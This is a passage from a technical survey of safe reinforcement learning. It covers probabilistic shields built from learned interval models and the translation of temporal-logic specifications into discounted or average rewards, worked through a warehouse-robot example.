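Suppose an action leads to the stairwell with probability 0.005 to 0.02, to a wet landing with probability 0.1 to 0.3, and to the dock with probability 0.6 to 0.9. From the landing, the risk of a later fall is 0.1, and from the dock it is zero. The worst combination is 0.02, 0.3 and 0.68, which gives a risk of 0.05. The best is 0.005, 0.1 and 0.895, which gives a risk of 0.015. Robust value iteration repeats the worst-case calculation for every action and state until the values converge, assuming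 the agent always takes the action with the lowest worst-case risk.

An interval can also represent an opponent's behavior. The wide route succeeds with a probability between 0.1 and 0.5, depending on the pedestrian, and the adversary in a robust model may choose a different value from this range on each visit. But samples from a pedestrian who always steps aside would give a narrow interval around 0.5, which would exclude the lower probability of success when a pedestrian lingers.

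### Confidence and satisfaction

A guarantee based on a learned model involves two probabilities. Confidence is the probability that the intervals estimated from the samples contain all the true transition probabilities. Satisfaction is the probability that a run obeys the specification, provided the intervals do contain them.

If a thousand warehouses each have their own robot and their own tests, with a confidence of 0.95 and a required satisfaction probability of 0.99, then on average at most 50 of the robots have a wrong interval somewhere. Each of the others breaks its rule in at most one run out of a hundred. The guarantee doesn't cover the robots with a wrong interval, and some of them might break their rule in almost every run.

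Before anyone collects the data, the probability that a given robot will obey its rule in a given run is at least 0.95 × 0.99, or about 0.94. This product doesn't show that all runs of one robot share the same model, so a robot with a wrong interval doesn't become safer by running longer. More samples can increase the confidence or narrow the intervals, but a higher satisfaction probability requires a more cautious strategy.

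The confidence level must also apply to all the intervals jointly. If the robot's game has 24 possible transitions and the overall confidence must be 0.95, each interval can have at most a 0.05/24 chance, or about 0.002, of missing the true probability. Each interval is therefore wider than a 95 percent interval from the same data.

### A budget of risk

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) builds a shield from a learned model that gives an interval for each transition probability. The shield covers only safety requirements and uses an automaton to detect violations. The agent starts with a budget equal to the violation probability that the specification allows. Before each move, it states how much budget it will have in each possible next state. The shield accepts the move only if the average of these budgets, under the worst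 probabilities in the intervals, is at most the current budget.

The robot starts in the corridor with a budget of 0.05. A fall uses up a budget of 1, so with known probabilities, the robot can assign a budget of v to the dock before the first short trip if 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × v ≤ 0.05. The largest such v is 0.0404. The budget then drops to 0.0307, 0.0209, 0.0110 and 0.0010 over the next four trips. A sixth trip would need 0.01, so the robot may take it only with probability 0.104. This option raises the value of its plan from 3.49 to 3.52.

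Every state also has a minimum budget, which is an upper bound on the risk the agent can't avoid from that state under the worst-case transition probabilities. This minimum ensures that the agent always has an acceptable next move. The shield is sound by the first theorem, so every strategy that follows it keeps the violation probability within the limit.

The second theorem is that the shield is nearly optimal. For every safe strategy, some strategy that follows the shield earns almost as much. This is consistent with the impossibility result of Heck and colleagues, which concerns shields that receive only the agent's past and current choices. Here the shield also receives the agent's commitments for branches that the agent may never reach. In the coin example, the agent has to divide its budget between the landings before the toss. If it assigns 1 to the north landing, it must assign 0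 to the south one, and the shield will then block the south stairs.

The possible loss of reward depends on how precisely the program computes the minimum budgets. If they are too high by at most b, rewards lie between −Z and Z, and the initial budget exceeds its minimum by m, the loss is at most

2Z/(1−γ) · b/(b + m).

Suppose Z = 1, γ = 0.9, and the robot's initial minimum budget is 0.001 instead of zero. With b = 0.001 and m = 0.049, the bound is 0.4. If the minimum budgets are exact, following the shield causes no loss. The theorem also requires any simplified model used for the shield to preserve enough detail to identify the agent's history.

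Two further theorems apply these results to the true environment, provided the intervals contain its probabilities. Soundness carries over directly, but the bound on lost reward grows with the largest error η in the learned distributions. For the robot with γ = 0.9 and exact minimum budgets, an η of 0.001 gives a bound of about 8, which is more than the robot could earn under its rule. Even an η of 0.00001 leaves a bound of about 0.27. The theorem shows that the loss disappears with enough data, but it doesn't help a designer predict the loss from a realistic number of samples.

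Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested the method in six environments, two versions each of three tasks:

- In media streaming, the agent fills a buffer at a slow or a fast rate. In one version, it may use the fast rate at most 50 times in 100 steps, and it must respect this limit with probability at least 0.5.
- On a 15-by-15 grid, the agent slips on one move in ten. In one version, it must avoid bombs with probability at least 0.5. In the other, it must spend two consecutive steps at a medic, starting within ten steps of hitting a bomb, and must do so with probability at least 0.99.
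- In Pacman, the agent collects coins and must avoid a ghost with probability at least 0.95, or 0.5 in a version where it also slips.

The Pacman shield ignores the coins because they don't affect safety, so it needs only 4,624 states. The full game has up to 2²⁸ arrangements of coins for each position of Pacman and the ghost.

The experiments used between 10 and 20,000 samples of each action in each state, with an overall confidence of 0.95, and compared four shields. One used the true probabilities, one used the observed frequencies as if they were exact, and two used intervals, one with a known transition graph and the other with a graph learned from a known p_min. Both interval shields met the required satisfaction level. The shield based on observed frequencies often earned high rewards but frequently missed that level with small and moderate samples. As the number of samples grew, the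 rewards under the interval shields rose toward those under the shield with the true probabilities. With very few samples, the intervals were sometimes so wide that no shield could meet the threshold.

The measured safety rates are less informative than the theorems because they come from only 15 evaluation episodes for each of three training runs. A policy that broke the medic rule in 2 percent of episodes, twice the permitted rate, would still have about a 40 percent chance of completing all 45 without a violation.

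Once the shield is built, the safety guarantee covers both reward learning and deployment. Building the shield requires trying every action in every state many times, including actions that lead to bombs. This is harmless in an accurate simulator, but a robot that had to collect these samples beside real stairs would face the most danger during this phase, before the shield could protect it.

### Recomputing the shield during training

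Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, consider an agent without such a simulator. It knows the transition graph but not the probabilities, and it can only start from the initial state and act. The agent collects data, learns its policy and updates its shield in the same training process:

1. Estimate an interval for each transition from the counts so far, and compute a shield from the intervals.
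2. Train for 1,000 episodes. At each step, with probability 0.05, pick an action at random from all actions, including those that the shield blocks. Otherwise take the best action that the shield allows.
3. Return to step 1 with the new counts.

The shield allows an action if the agent can then stay safe for 100 steps with probability at least 0.95 under the worst probabilities in the intervals. If no action meets this condition, it allows actions whose probability is within 0.01 of the safest action's. It doesn't keep a budget for total risk, so, like the δ-shield, it can allow a small risk again and again.

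The shield gives little protection early in training. Before the first update, its intervals are based on no data, so almost every action looks unsafe and the shield mostly uses its fallback rule. If all actions look equally unsafe, that rule allows all of them. The random steps continue throughout training. An episode of 100 steps contains five of them on average, and the chance that it contains none is about 0.6 percent.

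Brorholt and colleagues let the agent ignore the shield on random steps because a cautious shield can prevent its own improvement. The shield blocks an action with a wide interval whether the action is dangerous or just untested, and the interval stays wide if the agent never tries the action. When the team restricted random steps to allowed actions, the agent eventually stopped trying new actions, which kept it from finding better routes in two of the five environments.

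In most of the environments tested, with each experiment repeated 100 times, the adaptive shield led to about as many violations during training as a shield computed from the true probabilities. Agents without a shield generally had more. The paper proves no bound on violations, and its default method of estimating intervals has no finite-sample guarantee.

The time between updates also matters. The table gives the average reward of the final policy and the probability that it produces an unsafe episode:

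| Environment | Update every 250 episodes | Every 500 | Every 1,000 | Every 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 14.94; 12.9% | 14.99; 10.5% | 14.89; 8.3% | 14.72; 7.0% |
| Antlion | −10.74; 9.7% | −10.46; 11.0% | 5.27; 4.5% | 6.06; 4.0% |
| Sinkholes | 78.71; 5.4% | 84.78; 4.1% | 57.05; 3.6% | 57.93; 3.6% |
| Gravity | −2.32; 0.0% | 2.95; 1.9% | 8.27; 3.9% | 12.92; 8.2% |

In the aircraft task, the agent avoids another plane whose altitude changes at random. In antlion, it walks around a predator; in sinkholes, it crosses a field of holes; and in gravity, it visits checkpoints near a gravity well. No update interval was best for every task. Frequent shield updates made the aircraft policy less safe and the gravity policy safer. Each update changes which actions are available, so the agent has to adapt its policy to the new shield. In the aircraft task, the final policy exceeded the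 5 percent limit at every setting.

In the gravity environment, the agent earned an average reward of 19.86 with a shield that used the true probabilities, and 4.5 percent of its episodes were unsafe. With the default adaptive shield, it earned 8.27 at a similar level of safety, so not knowing the true probabilities reduced the reward by more than half. Without a shield, the agent earned 30.35, but 99.2 percent of its episodes were unsafe.

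The shield's lookahead can also be too short. In a fifth environment, crossroads, the agent chooses between two roads and follows one for 100 steps. One road is safe, and the other is dangerous but gives a higher reward. With a lookahead of 75 steps or fewer, the agent took the dangerous road, and 40.1 percent of episodes were unsafe. With a lookahead of 100 steps, no episodes were unsafe, but the reward fell from 9.57 to 5.12.

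### A backup policy

*RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) trains two policies together. A task policy pursues reward, and a backup policy minimizes the probability of breaking a safety rule. When the task policy proposes an action, the shield computes the risk of taking it and then following the backup policy forever. If this risk is below a limit for the current step, the agent takes the action; otherwise, the backup policy acts.

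The limits for all steps must add up to at most ε, the total risk the specification allows. For a run that never ends, Goodall and Belardinelli suggest a limit of 6ε/(π²(t+1)²) at step t. If ε = 0.05, the robot's limit is 0.030 at the first step, so it may take the short route once. Two steps later it is back in the corridor, but its limit has fallen to 0.0034, so the shield blocks a second trip. The robot's value is then about 1.35, compared with 3.5 under the budget method. They therefore also describe a running budget that subtracts only the immediate risk of each step and then accounts for the agent having survived it.

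Their first theorem is that the total risk stays below ε if the backup policy's own risk is below ε at the start and the limits add up to at most ε. The proof omits the risk taken while the backup policy is acting. For example, with ε = 0.05, an unavoidable first move might carry a risk of 0.049, after which the backup policy is completely safe. The limit at the next step is 0.0076, so the task policy may take an action with a risk of 0.0075. The total risk is then about 0.056, which exceeds ε. A valid bound is the backup policy's initial risk plus the sum of the limits, which can approach 2ε. The original bound holds if the backup policy can avoid all risk, as it can for the robot.

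RECREG has three modes, which differ in how the shield computes the risk. In the exact mode, the designer supplies the transition probabilities, and the guarantee applies from the first step. In the model-based mode, the agent estimates the probabilities from its experience. In the model-free mode, it estimates the risk directly, without a model.

The two learning modes don't need the transition graph. They assume instead that if an action is too risky, the excess risk already shows within a known number of steps H. The model-based guarantee starts to apply once the agent has tried every action in every state on the order of

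(H/ε′)² · |S| · log(|A||S|/δ)

times, where ε′ is the permitted error in the risk. For 100 states, 4 actions, H = 10, ε′ = 0.005 and δ = 0.01, this is about 4 billion trials per action, before any constant factor. Until then, the agent has no guarantee. The statistical failure probabilities also add up from step to step. If each step has a failure probability of 0.0002, the confidence is at least 98 percent after 100 steps, but the bound is worthless after 5,000.

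According to a later theorem, the learned policy satisfies the safety constraint "with probability one". This probability refers to the convergence of learning, and the constraint still allows each run to break the rule with probability up to ε.

Goodall and Belardinelli compared RECREG's exact mode with ProbShield, an earlier shield for known probabilities that divides a risk budget among the possible next states. RECREG earned more reward in all four environments. On a grid with bombs, it earned 26.3 per episode and ProbShield earned 19.0. ProbShield preserves the optimal reward in theory, but the agent must learn both how to act and how to divide its budget, which becomes difficult when there are many actions and next states. In media streaming, RECREG's measured safety was 0.951, with a standard error or deviation of 0.009, slightly under the required 0.96.

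### Requirements that a risk budget cannot express

The four shields make different assumptions and cover different phases:

| Shield | What the designer must know | Guarantee while collecting data | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heck and colleagues | all probabilities | no data about probabilities needed | measured only as the share of choices allowed |
| Hamel-De le Court and colleagues | the graph or p_min | none; data come from a simulator | approaches the reward with known probabilities |
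| Brorholt and colleagues | the graph | none | less than half the reward with known probabilities in one environment |
| Goodall and Belardinelli | all probabilities, or a horizon H | only with known probabilities | above ProbShield's in four tests |

These methods can enforce a liveness requirement only if it has a deadline, as the medic rule does. Waiting in the corridor forever uses up no budget, so a shield based on risk alone allows it, just as a safety filter does. Goodall and Belardinelli enforce a requirement with a deadline in the Atari game Seaquest, where the agent must surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver. Their automaton for this rule has 31 states.

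A designer who knows the graph could combine two kinds of shield for a liveness requirement without a deadline. In a Markov decision process, the highest probability of satisfying an omega-regular specification equals the highest probability of reaching the winning region, so the transition probabilities matter only until the agent gets there. Until then, a risk budget could limit risky moves. Afterwards, a shield based on the graph, such as the counting shield of Anand and colleagues, could ensure that the agent keeps making progress.

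### Why samples cannot certify probability one

If the short route causes no falls in N tests, the 95 percent Clopper–Pearson interval for the probability of a fall per trip runs from zero to 1 − 0.025^(1/N). The upper end is about 0.0037 for 1,000 tests and 0.0000037 for a million, and it is positive for every N. At any positive risk per trip, a robot that keeps using the route eventually falls with probability one, so in the worst case within the interval, the probability of using the route forever without a fall is zero.

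The same data can justify a limited number of trips. If the robot's probability of falling must be at most 0.05, 1,000 clean tests justify 13 trips and a million justify about 13,900. Each trip requires about 72 clean tests. No finite number of tests justifies infinitely many trips, whatever positive λ the designer chooses.

Samples can still support the liveness part of the robot's rule, because one recorded arrival at the dock proves that the robot can reach it by the wide route. The safety part has to rely on the graph or on p_min.

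Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use p_min to rule out unseen transitions. They add up the lower ends of the intervals for all the next states that an action has produced. If the sum exceeds 1 − p_min, too little probability is left for another transition. With p_min = 0.01 and an overall confidence of 0.95 across the robot's 24 possible transitions, an action that always has the same outcome passes this test after 684 trials. An action with two equally likely outcomes needs about 95,000, because the test subtracts the uncertainty of both estimates. The simpler test described earlier, which rules out any outcome that hasn't appeared in enough trials, needs only about 1,000 trials per action even at 99.9 percent confidence, though neither test can give complete certainty.

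## Discounted reward as a substitute for the specification

So far the discounted reward has measured performance, separately from the specification. Many researchers instead translate the specification itself into a reward, so that an agent that maximizes the reward should also satisfy the specification. The agent can then use an ordinary learning algorithm and needs no transition graph.

Q-learning is the standard algorithm of this kind. For each state s and action a, the agent stores an estimate Q(s, a) of the discounted reward it will collect if it takes a in s and acts optimally afterwards. After each step, it moves Q(s, a) a little toward r + γ · max Q(s′, a′), where r is the reward it received, s′ is the next state, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. Minimax-Q, the version for games, uses the minimum instead if the opponent chooses the action in s′. These methods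 are "model-free" because the agent never estimates the transition probabilities. Their convergence proofs require the agent to try every action in every state infinitely often, so the warehouse robot has to use the short route while it learns.

### Paying for acceptance

*Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2018) explains why we can't simply reward the agent each time the automaton visits an accepting state. Suppose one strategy is certain to visit an accepting state every ten steps, while another has a one-half chance of visiting one at every step and a one-half chance of never visiting one. The average rewards per step are 0.1 and 0.5, so the agent prefers the second strategy, although only the first satisfies the specification with probability one.

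Sadigh and colleagues had tried a similar translation for Rabin conditions in 2014. They picked one pair (E, F), rewarded visits to F and imposed a much larger penalty for visits to E. Hahn and colleagues give an example in which no single pair works. An agent starts in one corner of a two-by-two grid and must eventually rest forever in either of the two neighboring cells, without ever entering the opposite corner. Each move takes it to one of its two neighboring cells with equal probability. The agent can succeed with probability one by moving once and then resting. But a reward based on one pair encourages it to rest in only one of the two cells. If it lands in the other, it moves again and is equally likely to return to the start or enter the forbidden corner, so it succeeds with probability only 2/3.

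Hahn and colleagues avoid the choice between pairs by using limit-deterministic Büchi automata. They also do not reward each visit. Their construction for Markov decision processes adds a final state to the product and fixes a number ζ between 0 and 1. Whenever the automaton makes an accepting transition, the run moves to the final state with probability 1−ζ and otherwise continues as before. The agent tries to maximize its probability of reaching the final state. A run with k accepting transitions reaches it with probability 1−ζᵏ, and a run with infinitely many reaches it with probability 1, however rare they are.

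If the pedestrian always lingers, a robot that always takes the wide route reaches the final state with probability one for every ζ. A robot that always takes the short route reaches it with probability 0.91 for ζ = 0.9, 0.50 for ζ = 0.99 and 0.09 for ζ = 0.999. Its true probability of obeying the rule is zero, because without the final state it would eventually fall.

The main theorem is that, for every ζ above some threshold below 1, any strategy that maximizes the probability of reaching the final state also maximizes the probability of satisfying the specification. If the agent can satisfy the specification with probability one, every ζ works, because a strategy that reaches the final state with probability one has no chance of settling in a component without accepting transitions.

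If the agent can't win almost surely, the choice of ζ matters. Suppose one route passes twenty accepting states and then ends in a trap, while another satisfies the specification with probability 0.5 and passes no accepting states when it fails. The first route reaches the final state with probability 1−ζ²⁰, which is 0.88 for ζ = 0.9, so the agent chooses it. The agent chooses the second route only if ζ is above 0.966. The proof shows that, in general, ζ is high enough if (1−ζ)f < d, where f is the largest expected number of accepting transitions before a run settles and d is the difference in success probability between the best and second-best strategies. Here f is 20 and d is 0.5, so any ζ above 0.975 is enough. Both f and d depend on transition probabilities that the agent doesn't know.

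Numerical precision can also make a low ζ unsuitable where the theorem permits it. Hahn and colleagues tested Q-learning on a model with two chains of states. The first chain has accepting transitions throughout but ends in a component without any, and the second has none until it reaches an accepting component. At low ζ, the learner rated the chains equally and mixed them, so it succeeded with probability 0.5. It identified the second chain as the right one only at higher values. With twenty accepting transitions and ζ = 0.5, the first chain would score 0.999999, which is hard to distinguish from 1 by sampling.

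### Rewards for stochastic games

Hahn and colleagues' automata don't work in games with an opponent, where the opponent can exploit the automaton's guesses. Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Games with Linear Temporal Logic Objectives*, therefore use deterministic Rabin automata. For a single pair (E, F), they let the discount factor depend on the state:

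- In a state of F, the agent receives 1−γ_F, and the discount factor is γ_F.
- In a state of E, it receives nothing, and the discount factor is γ_E.
- In every other state, it receives nothing, and the discount factor is γ.

The three factors satisfy γ_E < γ_F < γ < 1. If we discounted only in the states of F, the discounted rewards from infinitely many visits would sum to (1−γ_F)(1 + γ_F + γ_F² + …) = 1, however far apart the visits were. Discounting this way is equivalent to ending the run with probability 1−γ_F at each visit, as in Hahn and colleagues' construction. If the run keeps returning to E, the heavier discount there reduces later rewards to nearly zero.

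Suppose all three discount factors tend to 1, with 1−γ shrinking much faster than 1−γ_F, and 1−γ_F much faster than 1−γ_E. Bozkurt and colleagues prove that, for every pair of memoryless deterministic strategies, the value tends to the probability of satisfying the Rabin condition. Since there are finitely many such strategies, there is a threshold γ′ above which minimax-Q converges to a strategy with the highest worst-case probability. The theorem doesn't give a way to find γ′ without knowing the game.

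For several Rabin pairs, the method makes one copy of the game for each pair and lets the agent switch between copies. The guarantee is then weaker. The agent's probability of winning is at least its highest probability of reaching a state where it can satisfy some single pair almost surely. This bound can be zero even in a game that the agent always wins. In one of the paper's examples, the opponent repeatedly sends the run to s₁ or s₂. One pair requires infinitely many visits to s₁, and the other requires infinitely many visits to s₂ and finitely many to s₁. Every run satisfies one of the pairs, but the opponent chooses which, so the agent cannot guarantee either particular pair.

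Bozkurt and colleagues (2021) remove this limitation by using parity automata, which accept a run if the largest priority that recurs infinitely often is odd. With κ priorities and a small number ε, a state of priority c has a discount factor of 1−ε^(κ−c) and gives a reward of ε^(κ−c) if c is odd and zero if c is even. As ε tends to zero, the value again tends to the satisfaction probability, now for every omega-regular specification. But with seven priorities and ε = 0.01, the discount factor at priority 0 is 1−10⁻¹⁴, which makes learning extremely slow. Their algorithm therefore starts with one priority and adds others only when the agent needs them.

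### The discount threshold

A simplified version of the robot's task shows how much depends on the discount factor. Suppose the robot receives a reward of 1 for reaching the dock once, the pedestrian always lingers, and each attempt on either route takes one step. With γ = 0.99, the short route is worth

0.99 × 0.99 ≈ 0.980,

and the wide route is worth

0.1 × 0.99 / (1 − 0.9 × 0.99) ≈ 0.908.

The robot therefore chooses the short route, which can end in the stairwell, over the wide route, which reaches the dock with probability one. A delay of about ten attempts reduces the expected discounted reward more than a 1 percent risk of never arriving does.

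Let q be the chance of success per attempt on the wide route and r the risk of a fall on the short route. The wide route is better exactly when

1 − γ < q/(1−q) · r/(1−r).

The right-hand side is the product of the odds of getting through on the wide route and the odds of falling on the short one.

| Success on the wide route | Risk on the short route | The wide route is better if γ is above |
|---|---|---|
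| 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.98990 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.99888 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.99990 |
| 0.1 | 0.0001 | 0.999989 |
| 0.1 | 0.000001 | 0.99999989 |

Every row has the same transition graph and winning strategy, but the discount factor that leads the robot to that strategy varies. For any γ fixed in advance, some values of q and r make the robot choose the short route. This calculation concerns one particular reward. According to *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability*, Alur and Bansal's team proved more generally, in their 2021 framework, that no translation of reachability into discounted reward preserves optimal or even near-optimal strategies.

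Hahn and colleagues' construction has the same problem if we discount for the time the run takes to reach the final state, as standard Q-learning does. For the robot's full rule, with one step per attempt, the threshold is again 0.99888, whatever the value of ζ.

The state-dependent factors don't remove the threshold either. Bozkurt and colleagues used γ = 1−10⁻⁶, γ_F = 1−10⁻⁴ and γ_E = 1−10⁻² in their 2020 experiments. With these settings and the original step counts, the wide route is worth about 0.83 from the dock and the short route about 0.01, so the robot chooses correctly. But if the risk of a fall were one in a million, the short route would be worth about 0.98. The robot would choose the short route for any nonzero risk below about 0.00002 per trip, and would then eventually fall with probability one.

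A designer who knows p_min can choose a safe discount factor for this small game. If q and r are both at least 0.01, any γ above 0.99990 is enough. In larger games, the number of states also matters. If the wide route has the ten doors described earlier, which take 2,046 attempts on average, γ must be above about 0.999995, even though each step has a reasonable chance of success.

Choosing γ extremely close to 1 as a precaution has drawbacks. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* points out that most algorithms for discounted values become less stable as γ approaches 1, and that the necessary discount factor is hard to estimate because it depends on the unknown dynamics. In large problems, the learner must also approximate the values, for example with a neural network, and the approximation may be too coarse to separate the best action from the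 next best.

### What near-optimality implies

Below the threshold, even an exactly optimal strategy for the encoded reward may win with probability less than 1. Above it, an exactly optimal memoryless deterministic strategy wins almost surely, but an ε-optimal one may not. With γ = 0.9999, the wide route is worth 0.9990 and the short route 0.9899. The difference is 0.0091, so a learner with ε = 0.01 may still return the short route. As γ tends to 1, the difference tends to 0.01, the risk of a fall, so ε has to be smaller than a risk that the agent doesn't know.

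If the agent may randomize, no positive ε is small enough to guarantee that every ε-optimal strategy wins almost surely, because ε-optimality always allows some positive probability of taking a fatal action. Suppose ε = 0.001 and the robot randomly chooses a route at the start, taking the short one with probability 0.1 and otherwise the wide one. The strategy's value is about 0.0009 below the optimum, so it is ε-optimal, but the robot falls with probability 0.001. For a smaller ε, the robot could take the short route with a smaller probability.

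A high value can still guarantee a high probability of success. If the only reward is 1 for the first arrival at the dock, a run is worth at most 1 if the robot arrives and 0 if it doesn't. So if the value is 0.98, the robot arrives with probability at least 0.98.

This doesn't carry over to rules that require infinitely many visits, because the robot can collect most of the reward before it breaks the rule. With ζ = 0.9 and γ = 0.99, always taking the short route has a value of 0.83 but satisfies the robot's full rule with probability zero. The wide route satisfies the rule with probability one but has a value of only 0.50, so a user who saw only these values would wrongly choose the short route.

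### Discounting the logic itself

Instead of trying to make a reward agree with an LTL formula, we can change what the formula means. Alur, Bastani and colleagues (2023), in *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL*, study a logic in which each run receives a number between 0 and 1 instead of a verdict of true or false. Each temporal operator has a discount factor λ below 1:

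- "Eventually p" has the value λⁿ if p first holds at step n, and 0 if it never does.
- "Always p" has the value 1−λⁿ if p first fails at step n, and 1 if it never does.
- "Not φ" has the value of φ subtracted from 1, and "φ and ψ" has the smaller of the two values.

An agent that maximizes the expected value tries to reach its goals early and postpone its failures. With λ = 0.9, a robot that always takes the short route has a value of about 0.95 for "always not stairwell", although it breaks this rule with probability one. No run satisfies the contradiction "always p, and eventually not p", but at λ = 0.99 a run in which p holds for 69 steps and then fails has a value of about 0.5 for it.

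Alur and colleagues prove that discounted LTL can be PAC-learned without prior information about the transition probabilities, whereas ordinary LTL cannot. The proof uses a horizon T of at least log ε/log λ, where λ is the largest discount factor in the formula. Two runs with the same labels up to step T differ in value by at most ε. The learner can therefore treat the task as lasting T steps, record the labels seen so far, and collect the formula's value as a reward at the end. With λ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, T must be at least 459.

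The construction shows that such an algorithm exists, but it isn't practical for long horizons. In the robot's warehouse, a state can be labelled "dock", "stairwell" or neither, so there are up to 3⁴⁵⁹ possible label histories, a number with 219 digits. The paper's definition of PAC learning requires a bound on the number of mistakes, but the bound need not be polynomial.

Discounting makes safety learnable because very rare accidents barely change the discounted value. In one of the paper's examples, the agent must stay in a safe state, where one of two actions carries a small risk of leaving it at every step. If this risk is 0.0001 and λ = 0.99, always taking the risky action has a value of about 0.990, compared with 1 for the safe action. The difference is less than 0.01, so a learner with ε = 0.01 doesn't have to find out which action is risky. Under ordinary LTL, always taking the risky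 action satisfies the requirement with probability 0, while always taking the safe one satisfies it with probability 1.

If all operators have the same discount factor λ, the formula's value is an ordinary discounted reward. Alur and colleagues prove this by building a reward machine, a finite automaton that outputs a reward on each transition. For a single label p, the machine gives a reward of 1−λ at every step if p holds at the start and 0 otherwise, so the discounted total is 1 or 0. To negate a formula, the construction replaces each reward c with (1−λ)−c. For more complicated formulas, it combines several machines and tracks which has the highest discounted total so far. An optimal finite-memory strategy therefore always exists, and an algorithm can compute it when the Markov decision process is known.

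When a specification uses different discount factors, the optimal strategy may need infinite memory. In the paper's example, an agent waits for a random time in a first state, then chooses how long to stay in a second state before moving to a third. It must eventually stay in the second state, with discount factors λ₁ for "eventually" and λ₂ for staying, and it must eventually reach the third state, with discount factor λ₂. If λ₁ = 0.9 and λ₂ = 0.99, the best stay lasts about 74 steps if the wait was one step, 127 if it was ten and 475 if it was fifty. The wait can be arbitrarily long, so no finite memory can record its length.

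### Parameters that change during learning

If no fixed discount factor suits every environment, the learner can keep changing the factor. *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* describes one such method, by Le and colleagues (2024). They translate LTL specifications into long-run average reward and solve a series of discounted problems whose discount factors approach 1. The factor eventually passes the unknown threshold. The values of the learned strategies converge to the optimal value, but the analysis doesn't show how long convergence takes.

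*Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* uses no discounted reward. In stage k, the learner assumes that every nonzero transition probability is at least 2⁻ᵏ. It then tries to find a strategy whose success probability is within 2⁻ᵏ of the best, allowing a 2⁻ᵏ chance that it fails to find one. If a robot only has to reach the dock once and the pedestrian always lingers, the smallest nonzero transition probability and the difference between the two routes' success probabilities are both 0.01. From stage 7 on, 2⁻ᵏ is below 0.01, so any deterministic memoryless strategy within 2⁻ᵏ of the best is optimal. If the risk on the short route were one in a million, this would not happen until stage 20.

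The failure probabilities add up to a finite number, so with probability one only finitely many stages return a suboptimal strategy. Convergence of the values alone would allow the learner to return slightly suboptimal strategies forever. But the learner can't detect which stage is the last to return a suboptimal strategy. The paper also gives a lower bound on the difference in value between optimal and suboptimal strategies when all probabilities are fractions with known denominators. For the robot's task, with three states, two actions and denominators of at most 100, the bound is about 4 × 10⁻³⁰, so the guarantee starts at stage 98 instead of stage 7.

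On nine standard benchmarks, the quality of the learned strategies stopped changing at a median of stage 2. In the dining philosophers benchmark, the learner's upper and lower bounds on the success probability only began to converge around stage 16. The learner therefore had an optimal strategy long before it could confirm that the strategy was optimal.

### Average reward

Average reward has no discount factor and therefore no discount threshold. But rewarding each accepting visit still leads to the gamble that Hahn and colleagues describe, because a strategy that can become permanently unable to reach the goal can have a higher average reward than one that is certain to succeed.

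This can't happen if every state stays reachable from every other. The best average reward is then the same from all states, so an optimal memoryless strategy must earn that average in every component where it may settle. If the average is positive, the agent keeps making accepting visits in whichever component it settles in, and so satisfies the Büchi condition with probability one. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* builds on this by constructing a reward machine that also keeps every state of the product reachable from every other.

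The agent learns with differential Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate r̄ of the best average reward and moves Q(s, a) toward r − r̄ + max Q(s′, a′). The guarantee holds in the limit and requires the agent to keep updating every state-action pair, with no pair's share of the updates shrinking toward zero.

The method covers only absolute liveness specifications, which no finite series of mistakes can violate. Any satisfiable specification φ becomes one if we replace it with "eventually φ", but this changes the requirement. The robot would have to avoid the stairwell and keep returning to the dock only from some moment on. If someone carries it back upstairs after each fall, it could fall any finite number of times and still satisfy the new specification.

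### Keeping the specification and the reward separate

An encoded reward also leaves open how the agent should pursue any other goal. Adding a reward for that goal lets the agent trade one reward for the other. Suppose the robot earns 1 for each arrival at the dock, with γ = 0.9 and the original step counts, and the designer adds a penalty for falling. If the pedestrian lingers, the robot prefers the wide route only when the penalty is above 90. If the risk of a fall is one in a million, the penalty has to be above about 910,000. So the right penalty, like the right discount factor, depends on probabilities the agent doesn't know.

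Wen and Topcu's learning algorithm avoids this trade-off by using the transition graph to satisfy the specification and samples only to improve the reward. The designer can then set γ = 0.9 for performance without affecting whether the robot wins. The average-reward method also ranks the two goals instead of adding them, but without a graph, the agent must learn from samples which strategies are most likely to satisfy the specification.

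Bozkurt and colleagues object that Wen and Topcu's approach requires a known graph, a specification that a deterministic Büchi automaton can express, and an almost-surely winning strategy. Encoded rewards need none of these, but they offer much weaker guarantees after a fixed number of samples:

| Approach | What the agent must know about transitions | After finitely many samples | In the limit |
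|---|---|---|---|
| encoded reward with fixed parameters (Hahn and colleagues; Bozkurt and colleagues) | nothing | no guarantee for the specification | highest satisfaction probability, if the parameters are close enough to 1 |
| discounted LTL (Alur and colleagues) | nothing | near-optimal discounted value with high probability, but no guarantee for the ordinary formula | the same |
| *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* | nothing | no guarantee at a known stage | only optimal strategies from some stage on |
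| average reward | that every state stays reachable | no guarantee | highest satisfaction probability for absolute liveness |
| separate specification and reward (Wen and Topcu) | the transition graph | satisfaction with probability one, even during learning; near-optimal reward with high probability at all but a limited number of steps | the same |

If a robot's samples happen to include no falls, raising the discount factor can't help, because the robot has learned its values as if the short route through the warehouse were harmless.

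Encoded rewards are more useful when the agent starts outside its winning region and knows the graph. It can then compute the region and receive a single reward of 1 for entering it. After entering, the agent can switch to an almost-surely winning strategy, so the discounted value is a lower bound on its probability of satisfying the specification. Discounting may still lead the agent to prefer a faster but riskier route into the region, but it doesn't affect whether the agent satisfies the specification once inside.
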